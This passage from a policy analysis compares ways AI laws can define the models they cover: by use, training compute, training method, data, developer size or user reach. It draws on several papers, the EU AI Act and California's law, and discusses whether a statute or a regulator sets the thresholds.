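Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because their uses raise different concerns. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help make decisions about people, so one set of rules can address their similar concerns about discrimination and unexplained decisions. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. These uses raise other concerns, such as unsuitable content, breaches of confidentiality and security flaws.

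They argue that a regulator who targets the model can rely only on its technical properties, such as size and compute, which provide little information about any particular harm. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Testing the model alone doesn't solve this, because its effects depend on how a business adapts it and how employees use it. They therefore recommend regulating uses and consequences in most cases.

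The closing chapter of Adams and colleagues' handbook goes further and suggests that some laws need no definition of AI. A ban on discrimination in hiring can cover a human manager, a spreadsheet and a chatbot. The chapter also warns against writing assumptions about current technology into law. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, which made it hard to classify later data networks.

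However, regulating use can put duties on people who know little about the model. The handbook repeats an example in which a teacher uses a language model to evaluate students, which may turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one under the EU Act. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have a provider's duties, and neither can inspect how the model was trained. Wang and colleagues agree that model developers should keep some responsibility, since they control the core components.

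The stronger objection is that training determines some dangers. Someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon won't follow rules about proper use. If the parameters are public, the developer can't recall every copy. Only a rule that applies before release can prevent that person from getting the model.

Wang and colleagues accept this objection for some risks. They would allow technical criteria if three conditions hold:

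- Rules about uses and outcomes are impractical for the risk in question.
- The harm is severe and plausible, and it results from the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They think such criteria may be needed for catastrophic risk, which they compare to nuclear safety, where waiting for an accident would be unacceptable. Heim and Koessler say that rules about discrimination in hiring or education should generally depend on the application, not on compute. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles and main claims suggest, since both would allow compute thresholds for catastrophic risks but not rely on them for everyday harms.

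They differ in emphasis. Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at every step between intending harm and causing it. An attacker still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skills, so governments can screen orders and license laboratories. As long as these barriers hold, there is less need for rules about models. But Wang and colleagues warn that AI could shorten the process or find ways to use materials nobody controls, in which case rules for models would matter more.

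### The developer

In 2025, some people proposed regulating large AI companies as entities rather than regulating their models one by one. Adams and colleagues cite an argument by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, that thresholds based on the developer can capture the major companies while sparing startups. Such a rule could also cover everything a company does, including its internal use of unfinished models. Regulators would have fewer disputes over whether a fine-tuned version counts as a new model, because the company's duties would be the same either way.

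A definition based on a developer's size could miss a small organization that builds a dangerous model. California's law partly closes this gap, since its basic duties apply to every frontier developer and only the additional ones depend on revenue. But a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, even if it could train a model as capable as its largest competitor's. Spending on AI development would better indicate what such a company can build.

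A company threshold also can't replace a definition of the technology. A supermarket chain has large revenues and may use AI to forecast demand for milk, but nobody proposes to regulate it like OpenAI. The law still has to specify what kind of AI work brings a company under the rules, so lawmakers still have to settle whether to define that work by compute or generality, though less depends on the exact answer.

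### Comparing the options

| Basis | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out | Updating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Narrow self-supervised models | General models trained in other ways | Needs new wording when methods change |
| Range of tasks | Versatile but weak models, unless the test sets a high standard | Narrow models with one dangerous ability | Needs new tests as models improve |
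| Training compute | Large scientific models, unless the law also requires generality | Efficient models and models improved after training | A new number is enough, but its direction is disputed |
| Training data | Safe models that handle sensitive records | Models that derive dangerous information from harmless data | Needs new categories of data |
| Use | Simple software in regulated fields | Models that people misuse in secret | Rarely needed for technical reasons, but gaps need new laws |
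| Developer | Harmless models from large companies | Dangerous models from small companies | A new financial figure is enough |

Another possible basis is the number of users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that one of the JRC studies suggests it as an indicator of systemic risk. The EU already uses a similar measure for online platforms, which have extra duties once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold based on users would include popular models that were trained with little compute, but it can't identify a dangerous model before release.

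Heim and Koessler propose combining these measures so that cruder ones trigger less costly and less final duties. US environmental regulators do this when they check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before ordering a full risk assessment. For AI, exceeding a compute threshold would be enough to require notification and tests, and the test results would determine whether expensive safeguards were required. Rules about use would cover discrimination in hiring whether or not the software was general-purpose, and data protection law would cover private information in training sets. None of these duties requires a definition based on self-supervision or unlabeled data.

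### Statute or regulator

Any numerical threshold in the law will need revision. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", defined by a fixed processing speed. The Institute for Law & AI reports that officials had to update the figure six times in a decade as ordinary computers became faster, and that the controls still became less and less effective.

Because the EU left its compute test to guidelines, the Commission could raise the proposed threshold tenfold without returning to the legislature. This flexibility also left companies uncertain, since the final guidelines appeared only two weeks before the duties took effect. Even with this flexibility, Adams and colleagues expect the guidelines to remain slightly behind the most advanced models. California's threshold is in the statute, so companies can rely on it for longer, but only the legislature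 can change it.

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts no longer have to defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Under the decision, Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, but it has to do so clearly. The introduction to Adams and colleagues' handbook therefore goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. If a federal law used "broad data" without defining it or clearly authorizing an agency to define it, a court would decide what the phrase meant.

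A regulator can adjust a number more easily than it can correct a mistaken assumption in the statute. The EU definition covers only models that perform tasks "competently", which suggests that less competent models don't need these rules. Adams and colleagues point out that incompetence is often a reason to regulate people. The Commission can clarify how competent a model must be, but only the legislature can remove the word from the definition.

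South Korea avoids some of these problems by leaving only the compute figure to a government decree. A legislature that follows this approach could also require the regulator to review the figure every year and publish its reasons, so that companies have some warning before it changes.
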